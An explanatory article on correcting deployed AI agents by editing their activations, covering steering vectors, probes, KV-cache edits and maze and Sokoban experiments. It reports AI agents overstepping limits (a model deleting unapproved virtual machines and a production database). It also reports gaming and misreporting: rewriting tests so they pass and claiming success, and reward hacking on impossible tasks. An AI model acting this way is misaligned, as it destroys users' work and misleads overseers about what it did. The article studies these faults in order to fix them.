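# Correcting a deployed AI agent by editing its internal state

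## Agents, internal states and the places where behaviour can be corrected

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts on them, and sees the result. Game-playing programs, robots and coding assistants built on language models are all agents. When an agent misbehaves after release, its developer can give it new instructions, train it further, or alter its activations while it runs. Activations are the numbers the agent's network computes between an observation and the next action. *Activation Engineering*, a short entry on LessWrong, an online forum where researchers posted several of the early experiments, defines the practice as directly manipulating the activations of a trained model and contrasts it with fine-tuning and prompting.

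Agents need correction after release because testing beforehand does not catch every fault. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which a user inside the company authorised the model to delete three named virtual machines. When the model could not find machines with those names, it substituted three others without asking, killed the processes running there and may have destroyed unsaved work. After the public release, a developer said the same model had damaged his live production database, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

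### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a function that gives the wrong number of days for leap years, causing one test to fail. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that such a request starts in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the language model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to run the tests. If it makes a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model responds with a message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

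In the leap-year case, the agent runs the tests, reads the failure and opens the source file. It can then correct the rule, or it can open the test file and change the expected answer from 366 to 365, after which the test passes and the agent reports success. Suppose it has begun to edit tests this way regularly.

The reward in training is a likely source of the habit. As *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes, the training environment usually supplies a snapshot of a project, a description of the problem and a hidden set of tests, and the task counts as solved if the tests pass. Collecting the reward without doing the intended work is called reward hacking. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) isolated this behaviour with coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, so any model that passed had cheated. Frontier models cheated often, and stronger models generally cheated more.

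The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that an automated review found tampering with the tests in 3.69% of training attempts by one model, Qwen-Turbo, in an environment the team had already hardened against known shortcuts. Those attempts passed 47.29% of the time, compared with 59.99% for the model overall. Attempts that retrieved the finished solution from elsewhere passed 72.34% of the time. These are correlations, and the model may tamper mostly on tasks it is already failing.

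### Weights, activations and stored memory

The policy is the trained network that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. For a coding agent, the policy is the language model, and the harness only passes messages back and forth. The network's weights are the numbers that training sets. A large model has billions of them, and they stay fixed while the agent works. The activations depend on the input, so they change at every step of the loop.

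Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream, a central idea in Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In the notation of a 2026 review of that paper, one block of the network computes

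$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h h(x_i), \qquad x_{i+2} = x_{i+1} + m(x_{i+1}).$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector that enters the block. Each $h$ is an attention head, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ is a small network that works on the token's own vector. After the last block, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. Layers only add to the vector, so whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to read and change an agent's state.

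Attention also gives the agent a kind of memory. Each attention head computes a key and a value from every token's vector, and a query from the current token's vector. It compares the query with the keys of the current and all earlier tokens, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. This is how the test failure the leap-year agent read twenty steps ago can influence the edit it is about to write.

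Keys and values for past tokens do not change as new text arrives, so the machine running the model can save them in a key-value cache. Bolin notes that each new Codex prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. *Inside the Codex Agent Loop* (2026), a practitioner's guide, explains that the provider keeps the key-value state of this shared beginning. For an ordinary agent, the cache only saves time, because recomputing it from the text would give the same numbers. This is no longer true once somebody edits the activations, because tokens processed during the edit leave altered keys and values in the cache, and these continue to affect later tokens after the edit has ended. In long sessions, most of the old cache can also stop matching the prompt, because Codex replaces a conversation that nears the model's input limit with a shorter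 list of items.

Some game-playing agents and robots use recurrent networks instead, which carry a fixed-size memory from step to step. In the most common design, the long short-term memory network, the main part of that memory is the cell state $c_t$, which the network updates by

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ holds numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory is kept, and $i_t \odot g_t$ is the new material. The network keeps no growing transcript. An edit to the cell state is multiplied by the forget gate at every step. With a gate value of 0.9, about 35% of the edit is left after ten steps, ignoring any change it causes in the gates and the new material.

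### Concepts as directions

To correct the test-rewriting agent from inside, an engineer has to know which change to these thousands of numbers would make it stop. Most methods start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each number in the vector. Under this hypothesis, if $v$ is a vector of length one along that direction, the projection $v \cdot x$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the activations $x$ (*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, 2026).

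The word "linear" covers three claims, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists separately: simple classifiers can read concepts from activations, moving the activations along certain directions changes the output, and activations are sums of such directions. The first can hold without the second, because the model may not use the information that a classifier can read. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some features are approximately linear, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all are. According to the paper, steering often works even if the hypothesis holds only partially, although directions can drift between layers.

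A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. For the coding agent, an engineer would record the activations just before each file edit, label each record according to whether the edit weakened a test, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for the tampering cases and near 0 for the rest. On new activations, $p$ is then the estimated probability that the agent is about to tamper.

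A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to the activations to push behaviour one way. The usual recipe needs no classifier. The engineer collects activations from two contrasting sets of examples, here honest repairs and tampered tests, averages each set, and subtracts:

$$v = m_{\text{honest}} - m_{\text{tamper}}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the difference of means is the least disruptive way to turn one cloud of activations into the other only if both clouds are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same spread, so that they differ only in position. Activations in real models often fall into several clusters depending on context. The activations of an agent that rewrites expected values might fall into a different cluster from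 those of an agent that deletes failing tests, and a single average shift would then fit neither cluster very well.

The examples can also mislead. If most of the tampering records come from long sessions full of failed attempts, the difference of means will reflect session length and repeated failure as well as tampering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) states more generally that a direction recovered from a finite dataset of contrasting examples may pick up whatever else occurs alongside the target.

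Even with a perfectly chosen dataset, adding one concept to a model's internal state can change others, because of how the network represents concepts. A model has to represent far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, summarised in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), it does this by letting the features' directions overlap. Suppose, in two dimensions, that one concept lies along $(1, 0)$ and another along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Adding 2 units of the first also raises the reading on the second by $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. The second reading would stay the same only if the two directions were at right angles.

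Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to pull overlapping features apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where almost all the amounts $f_i$ are zero for any given input. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many directions at once. Nobody has to label examples in advance; a person looks afterwards at the inputs that activate each $d_i$ and gives it a name. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes an early use that extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. For the coding agent, such a dictionary might contain a feature for editing test files that is separate from one for long sessions, something that the difference of means cannot promise. The gain is less certain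 in practice, since *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* cites growing evidence that sparse autoencoders often do worse than simple linear methods.

Whichever method supplies a direction, its name may not describe what it represents. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examined directions for concepts such as correctness, safety and social bias in question answering, and argues that their effects depend on how the labels match the model's distribution over answers. In its experiments, shared directions could be used to measure how concentrated that distribution was before the model answered. A probe for "correct" might therefore be measuring something closer to whether the model has settled on one answer. The name "test tampering" would be similarly doubtful until somebody checked how that direction affects the agent's behaviour.

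### Reward, weights, prompt and activations

Reward shapes an agent's weights during training. The weights and the prompt together determine the activations, which determine the action. A correction can be made to the reward, the weights, the prompt or the activations.

| Where the correction enters | What a person needs | Earliest behaviour it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Control of training: the model, its tasks and the scoring rule | The next trained version |
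| Weights | The weights, or a training service from whoever holds them, plus corrected examples | The first session after the operator installs the new version |
| Prompt | Control of some part of the text that goes to the model | The next call to the model |
| Activations | Control of the software that runs the network | The next token or action |

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes attempts to correct one harmless fault at three of the four places. In November 2025 the company noticed that its models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Months later it traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward had scored answers containing creature words higher than answers without them. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5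 was already in training, and it had the same habit, so the company added an instruction against it to the prompt in Codex.

Changing the training reward is a natural first way to correct a coding agent, and it can work well. The Qwen Team added a judge of task quality and a monitor of the agent's behaviour to its test-based reward. Across three variants of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, the share of tasks the model solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. However, changing the reward does not affect an agent that is already deployed until the operator replaces its weights.

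Training on chosen examples changes the weights without a new scoring rule, though it also needs a training run and a release. Developers also move corrections from one place to another, such as from the prompt to the weights. OpenAI had deployed earlier models with extra cautionary prompts to stop them overwriting users' data, but it trained GPT-5.6 itself to be cautious. This left GPT-5.6 with a slightly lower score for avoiding overwrites than GPT-5.5.

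Control of the prompt is divided. According to Bolin, the provider's server sets the system message, which has the highest priority, the harness supplies the tools and instructions, and the user adds configuration files and requests. When permissions change mid-session, Codex appends a new message instead of editing the old ones, to preserve the cache. This is quick, and OpenAI says it puts its rules on when an agent must ask for confirmation in the system message partly because they can be updated rapidly there. A prompt-level correction can also be easy to undo. The goblin post, for example, includes a command that launches Codex without the goblin instruction.

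As *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out, editing activations requires no change to the weights. The edit takes effect within the computation already under way, but the engineer must first find a suitable direction, which takes examples and time. Fewer people can edit activations than can write prompts. Bolin notes that developers usually reach a model through a text interface. Customers who do so cannot write to the residual stream, whereas anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own machines can. Providers already have this access and use part of it. OpenAI serves two of its GPT-5.6 models with probes, classifiers that read activations during generation and can stop an unsafe answer, but stopping the answer does not change the computation that produced it.

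## What counts as an internal edit, and the argument for correcting with one

An internal edit is a deliberate change to an agent's activations or stored internal memory while it runs. New prompts and new weights also change the activations, but an internal edit overwrites values that the network has already computed or saved, and the rest of the computation continues from the new values.

### Five operations

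Most edits act on the vector $h$ at one layer, along a direction $v$ of length one. An engineer can add to the reading $v \cdot h$, set it to a chosen value $s$, or remove it:

$$\text{add: } h' = h + \alpha v \qquad \text{set: } h' = h + (s - v \cdot h)\,v \qquad \text{remove: } h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Take $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, so the reading is 3. Adding $-2v$ gives $(1, 4)$. Setting the reading to 0.5 gives $(0.5, 4)$. Removing the component along $v$ sets the reading to zero and gives $(0, 4)$.

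Adding a fixed amount and setting a fixed value have different effects when the state varies. If the agent's next state is $(0.2, 4)$, adding $-2$ gives $(-1.8, 4)$, while setting still gives $(0.5, 4)$, which this time raises the reading. An edit that sets a variable is called a latent override. If developers trained that variable to stand for a named concept, the override is also called a concept intervention.

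In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) set the reading only when it falls on the wrong side of a probe's boundary $m$. They also try mirroring the reading across the boundary, from $v \cdot h$ to $2m - v \cdot h$, so with a boundary at 4, a reading of 3 becomes 5.

A fourth operation replaces the activations with those from another run. For the coding agent that rewrites tests, an engineer could save the activations from a session in which it repaired the function honestly, and write them over the activations in a session where it is about to tamper with the tests. This does not turn the second session into the first. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) consider an added vector chosen to make the state at one token exactly equal a state from a run on a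 different prompt. They prove that the two runs almost surely differ again at the next token, even with the vector still in place, because each new state depends on its run's whole history, and the two histories differ.

The last operation changes the key-value cache once, after the model has read the prompt. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, compute the average difference between the keys and values for prompts that contain worked reasoning and those for prompts that contain bare answers. They then add these differences, $S_K$ and $S_V$, to the stored entries for one prompt token at every layer:

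$$K' = K + c_K S_K, \qquad V' = V + c_V S_V.$$

The method makes no further edits during generation, partly to stop the effects of repeated edits from accumulating. With it, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on a set of science questions but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on school mathematics.

### Boundary cases

Suppose an operator adds the same vector to the output of a linear layer at every token and never switches it off. The layer computes $Wx + b$. As Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out, the sum $Wx + b + \alpha v$ is just an ordinary layer with the bias $b + \alpha v$. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, give the general rule: an edit folds exactly into a linear layer if it has the form $h' = Mh + c$, and the new weights are then

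$$W' = MW, \qquad b' = Mb + c.$$

Setting and removing also have this form, with $M = I - vv^{\top}$ and $c = sv$. An edit that applies only when a reading crosses a threshold does not have this form, so it has to run alongside the network.

Having the software add the vector as the network runs produces the same outputs as folding it into the weights, but only the first counts as an internal edit. The operator can stop adding the vector before the next token, whereas reversing the folded version requires reinstalling the old weights. Evidence about how the vector affects behaviour applies to both versions.

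Some weight changes have no equivalent edit, though. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that small weight changes and small activation shifts have similar effects to a first approximation, but gives a simple case where they differ. A block computes $x + F(x)$, with both terms along the same axis. Training the output weights of $F$ can rescale $F(x)$ alone, giving $x + aF(x)$, but a linear edit after the block can only rescale the whole sum, giving $b(x + F(x))$.

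Another case is the soft prompt, a short series of learned vectors placed in front of the input. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes two such methods. In prompt tuning, the learned vectors enter the network where word vectors normally do, and the network computes everything else as usual. The result is therefore a prompt, although nobody can write it in words and installing it requires more access than a text interface gives. Prefix tuning in its usual form also supplies learned keys and values at every layer. These count as an internal edit because they change stored memory without being produced by any token.

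One could object that the line between prompts and edits is artificial. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a form of activation steering whose strength varies from token to token, and *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) proves that vector and matrix updates can replicate a prompt's effect on a standard transformer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows how editing an existing token can match the effect of adding one. An attention head takes a weighted average of token values. Suppose the last token has weight 3 and value 0, and an added instruction token would have weight 1 and value 8. Changing the last token's weight to 4 and its value to 2 instead gives the same average, since $4 \times 2 = 3 \times 0 + 1 \times 8$. The match holds for a single attention head with the rest of the context fixed, and it worsens as the query moves away from the one used to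 construct the edit.

Mishra and colleagues prove that almost surely no text prompt reproduces the full state that adding a vector creates at a layer of the network. There are only countably many prompts, and each leads to isolated points in a continuous space, so a shifted state almost always lands between them. The proof rules out only exact equality, and a prompt might still produce the same behaviour from a slightly different state. These results are a good reason to define an edit by where someone makes the change rather than by its effects, which can be very close to those of a prompt.

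The same rule applies to an agent's written notes. Suppose the coding agent has written in its notes file that expected values in tests are often out of date. Deleting that line changes the text that the harness sends to the model, so it is a correction to the prompt. Altering the keys and values that the model computed from the line would be an internal edit.

### Editing through a text description

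An engineer can also change activations by rewriting a description of them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models for this purpose. A verbalizer turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards them for making the rebuilt vector close to the original. To make an edit, the engineer rewrites part of the text, converts both versions back to vectors, and adds the difference $\Delta$ at a chosen strength:

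$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

This is an internal edit, since the rewritten text never enters the agent's prompt and only the vector reaches the network.

In one experiment, the team asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a scoring rule that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number. The team then changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activations at a single token and added the resulting vector there. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The experiment is a toy version of the test-tampering problem, in which the score also conflicts with the user's request. In another experiment, an edit meant to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time.

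In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) turned this one-token edit into a standing correction for reasoning models that check their work too often. He trained a verbalizer and reconstructor on the small model Qwen3-1.7B, then found 35 points in one of its solutions to a competition problem where it was about to start a check. At each point, he replaced the description's prediction of doubt with a prediction that the solution would continue. He averaged the 35 differences these edits made to the internal state into one fixed direction, and added it at paragraph breaks while the model worked on other problems.

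Single edits did roughly what their text described. When continuing from just before a paragraph that began with "Wait", the model expressed doubt 96.5% of the time. The edit lowered this to 74.2%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it to 94.1%. Over the full GSM8K test of 1,319 school mathematics problems, the averaged direction cut generated tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On harder competition problems, accuracy fell by 3.2 to 7.0 points across four model sizes. Some of the checks were probably useful. In the solution that supplied the direction, for example, the model expressed one doubt because it had calculated an area of 624 where the problem gave 288.

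A readable description makes an edit easier to specify, but it may be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer produces false claims about the input at a substantial rate. Vitenko's rebuilt vectors captured 63% of the variation in activations for web and chat text, but only 30% for reasoning traces. He did not test whether generic sentences written without looking at the activations would have produced an equally good direction.

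### The argument in six premises

Herbster and colleagues present activation steering as a run-time correction that does not depend on the cause of a fault. A malicious prompt, fine-tuning on bad data and a badly designed reward can all cause misbehaviour. Each of these affects the output only through the activations, so changing the activations could in principle correct the misbehaviour.

This is true of everything a network does. Some change to the activations would always produce the right action, because an engineer could overwrite the last layer with values that yield the correct next token. But the engineer would already have to know the correct token at every step, and would then have little need for the agent.

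The claim also doesn't establish that the fault has a form anyone can find. Suppose that in two dimensions the coding agent tampers with tests when its state is $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, and repairs the code when it is $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$. The activations completely determine the behaviour, but both groups have the mean $(0, 0)$, so the difference of means is zero and no linear probe can separate them. Even where a probe can find the fault, the direction it identifies may also carry information that the agent needs for honest work.

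The argument for correcting the coding agent with an internal edit therefore needs six premises:

1. The tampering has a representation in the activations that someone can find.
2. Changing the representation changes the behaviour as intended, so that the agent repairs the function and does not, for example, delete the test.
3. The effect lasts through a session of hundreds of tool calls.
4. The edit spares other behaviour, including legitimate changes to tests that really are wrong.
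5. The agent does not undo the edit, either by returning to its old course or through compensation elsewhere in the network.
6. The edit does better than retraining the agent or giving it an instruction.

An edit can satisfy several of these and still be a poor choice. Vitenko's direction reduced checking as intended, and its effect lasted through long answers. But it lowered accuracy on hard problems, and on GSM8K an instruction to solve concisely cut token use by 34.9% with almost no change in accuracy. How much an edit has to achieve also depends on the alternatives. A partial correction could be worthwhile for an operator who needs one today and cannot retrain the model for weeks.

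### Decoding a property and controlling it

A successful probe supports the first premise but is weak evidence for the second. Suppose that later layers use only the second number in the earlier state $(3, 4)$. A probe on the first number might still predict tampering perfectly, because the two numbers happen to vary together, but changing the 3 to a 0 would have no effect on the agent. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such signals epiphenomenal.

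*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) separates three levels of evidence for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A property is weakly decodable if a linear probe can read it from new data similar to the training data. It is strongly decodable if the probe still works, without retraining, after researchers alter the inputs so that the property's true value changes. It is steerable if the robot's actions change to match the altered value when researchers shift the activations until the probe gives that value.

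*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) describes failures that a probe could partly detect but fixed steering could not reliably correct. Liu studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. Liu then tried 29 configurations of fixed steering on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The same code successfully steered refusals, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the result.

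About 88% of the direction Liu found coincided with a general difference between correct and incorrect answers, so it was mostly not specific to the fault. Steering along that shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Probes and differences of means classified the failures about equally well but gave different directions, so classification accuracy alone was not enough to choose which one to edit along. The probe's signal was weak from the start, so these results don't show what would happen with an excellent probe. However, Liu cites work by Wang and colleagues on tool-calling agents in which a probe separated the cases almost perfectly and the model still failed to act on the information.

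Vitenko had a similar problem, even with a better probe. The probe predicted whether the next check would turn a wrong answer into a right one, and it ranked a useful check above another boundary about 84% of the time. But neither of the two selective methods he tried improved the trade-off between accuracy and length.

Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that some function vectors steer a model even though the logit lens does not reveal their task. Function vectors make a model perform a task that it would otherwise pick up from examples in the prompt. The logit lens is a method that converts activations from a middle layer directly into scores for the next token. An engineer who rejected every direction that the logit lens could not decode would therefore discard some that work.

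## Editing goals and plans in game-playing agents

Goals and plans are easiest to study in games. A person looking at a maze or puzzle can see the goal and which route leads to it, so they can check whether an activation thought to represent the goal really does. Two studies test the first two premises this way, one with a network that looks for cheese in mazes and one with a network that pushes boxes around a grid.

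### A maze network with the wrong goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. At each step, it receives a picture of the maze and assigns probabilities to moving in each of the four directions and to staying put. In training, it earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top-right corner.

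During training, going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner of the maze earned almost the same reward. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the corner instead. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. It is a good candidate for an internal edit because the agent can already get through the maze and only its destination is wrong.

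Mini and colleagues ran the network in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A simple classifier using three distances predicted whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy. The network was more likely to ignore the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or from the decision square.

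### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds to positions in the maze, so the layer has 32,768 activations. The researchers looked at pictures of the channels with the cheese in different places and found 11 that tracked the cheese's position.

A channel could track the cheese without affecting where the network goes. To test this, the researchers recorded the values of the 11 channels while the network processed one maze, then wrote them over the same channels while it processed another. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, values from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the values came from a maze with cheese in a different place, and in 11%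 when the cheese was in the same place.

The 11% means the channels also carry something other than the cheese's location. A second test was less clear. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, replacing the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese locations differed at random and by 0.88% when they matched. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. The cheese channels clearly affect the action probabilities more than the randomly chosen ones, but the difference between 1.26% and 0.88% is smaller than expected if they carried only location.

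The researchers then tried to redirect the network by hand. They picked a square in the maze and set the activation at the matching position in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to 5.5. This latent override changed one number out of 32,768. The network often moved towards the chosen square, even when there was cheese elsewhere.

To measure how well this worked, they took the shortest path to the chosen square and computed

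$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct move at step $i$. Taking the $t$-th root turns the probability of the whole path into a typical probability per step, so that long and short paths can be compared. In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, using a smaller value of 1.0 in each.

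These per-step probabilities multiply along a path. Over ten steps, 0.647 gives the network a 1.3% chance of walking straight to the target, and 0.695 gives 2.6%. The network can also reach the target by a detour, which this measure does not count.

Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that other parts of the network, which they had not found, also track the cheese. Editing the known channels leaves these other copies of the goal unchanged. Some of the gap could also come from the edit itself, since a single high number only roughly imitates the pattern that real cheese produces.

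### Edits that worked only in the wrong direction

Correcting this agent would mean making it more likely to go to the cheese or less likely to go to the corner. The researchers built a steering vector for each. The cheese vector is the network's activations for a maze with cheese minus its activations for the same maze without cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. For the top-right vector, they compared two versions of a maze, one of which had an open path to the extreme top-right corner. Adding this vector made the network more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make it less likely. Changing the strength made no appreciable difference.

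Each vector therefore worked only in the direction that makes the fault worse. This may be because the cheese vector mostly records the presence of cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, and it worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position. If the network already represents the cheese, adding the same information may do little.

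An operator could instead edit channel 55 to put a high value where the cheese really is. However, this edit became less reliable as the target moved away from the path to the top-right corner, and the unedited network also tends to ignore cheese far from the corner. The edit did raise the chance of reaching squares at every distance from that path, so it might help somewhat. The study shows that one can find a goal inside a network and partly control it, but it doesn't demonstrate a reliable repair of the misgeneralised goal.

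### Reading and rewriting a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban well even though nobody gave it a model of the game's rules or a search procedure.

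The agent is a recurrent network with three layers. Each layer has a cell state, the kind of memory used in a long short-term memory network, arranged as a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for each square. The agent runs all three layers three times before each move.

The researchers guessed that the agent might plan using two concepts, both defined for individual squares:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
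- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers let the agent finish each level, then labeled each square at each step with the value that had turned out to be correct. They trained linear probes to predict these values from the 32 numbers at a square. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

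A probe has one vector for each value. To change the plan at a square, the researchers took the vector for the value they wanted and added it to the cell state at that square. They tested this on levels with a short route and a long route, where the unedited agent takes the short one. In Agent-Shortcut levels the agent walks one of the routes, and in Box-Shortcut levels it pushes a box along one of them. There were 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

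The edit had two parts. The researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route at every step until the level ended. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route, or to the box's starting square, until the agent stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers made the same edits with random vectors of similar length.

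| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut, probe vectors | Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | Box-Shortcut, probe vectors | Box-Shortcut, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did much better than random ones, especially at layer 3. Each figure is an average over five probes. The random results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points in Agent-Shortcut levels at layer 3. In some cases, disturbing the short route was apparently enough to send the agent the other way.

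Success fell when the vectors were too small to change the plan or so large that they probably pushed the activations outside their normal range. Leaving out the "never" part also reduced success, much more for the agent's own path than for the box's route.

### Helping the agent solve levels it fails

These edits all replace a good plan with a worse one. An experiment in an appendix is more relevant to correction. Bush and colleagues used 200 "Cutoff" levels, in which one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box straight onto the nearby target, it blocks the corridor and can no longer finish the level. The unedited agent failed all 200.

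The researchers tried two edits, separately and together. The path edit added a direction vector at the corridor entrance, as if the agent planned to walk in. The box edit added a vector at the first box, as if the agent planned to push it out of the way. They repeated the edits until the agent moved that box. At suitable layers and strengths, the edits let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. At layer 2, the path edit was highly successful, while the box edit did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, the box edit was much more successful than the path edit.

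The edit to the agent's path is especially good evidence for the second premise because the rest of the network turned a change in the planned path into a different first push, even though the edit did not specify what to do with the box. The edit to the box's route is weaker evidence because it comes much closer to specifying the agent's move directly.

The same agent solved the vast majority of Cutoff levels without an internal edit when the researchers made it wait a few steps before moving. Waiting gives the network time to extend its plan and doesn't require anyone to know the solution.

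### Standard levels and individual channels

Bush and colleagues designed their levels by hand to have two clear alternatives. At about the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, edited a similar agent with 1.29 million parameters on hard levels from a standard collection. They raised the probe's score for the desired direction to at least a chosen value and set the scores for the other directions to zero. They report needing this more precise edit to see any effect on hard levels.

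Edits to the direction of a box worked 49.3% of the time. Some of the requested pushes would have made the level unsolvable, so the researchers also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious deadlock, which was 82.5% of the time. Edits to the agent's own direction worked much less often, at 7.1% and 20.7% on the same two measures.

Here too, a probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well an edit would work. The probe for which box the agent would move next had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) of 74.2, slightly above the 72.3 for the agent's direction, but edits based on the box probe worked only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers stopped applying an edit that had imposed a worse plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. This recovery is useful after a harmful edit, but a helpful edit might wear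 off in the same way.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a more detailed follow-up on the same network, found that the plan can be read directly from individual channels, without a probe. It identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, where a high value at a square means that the agent or a box will move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

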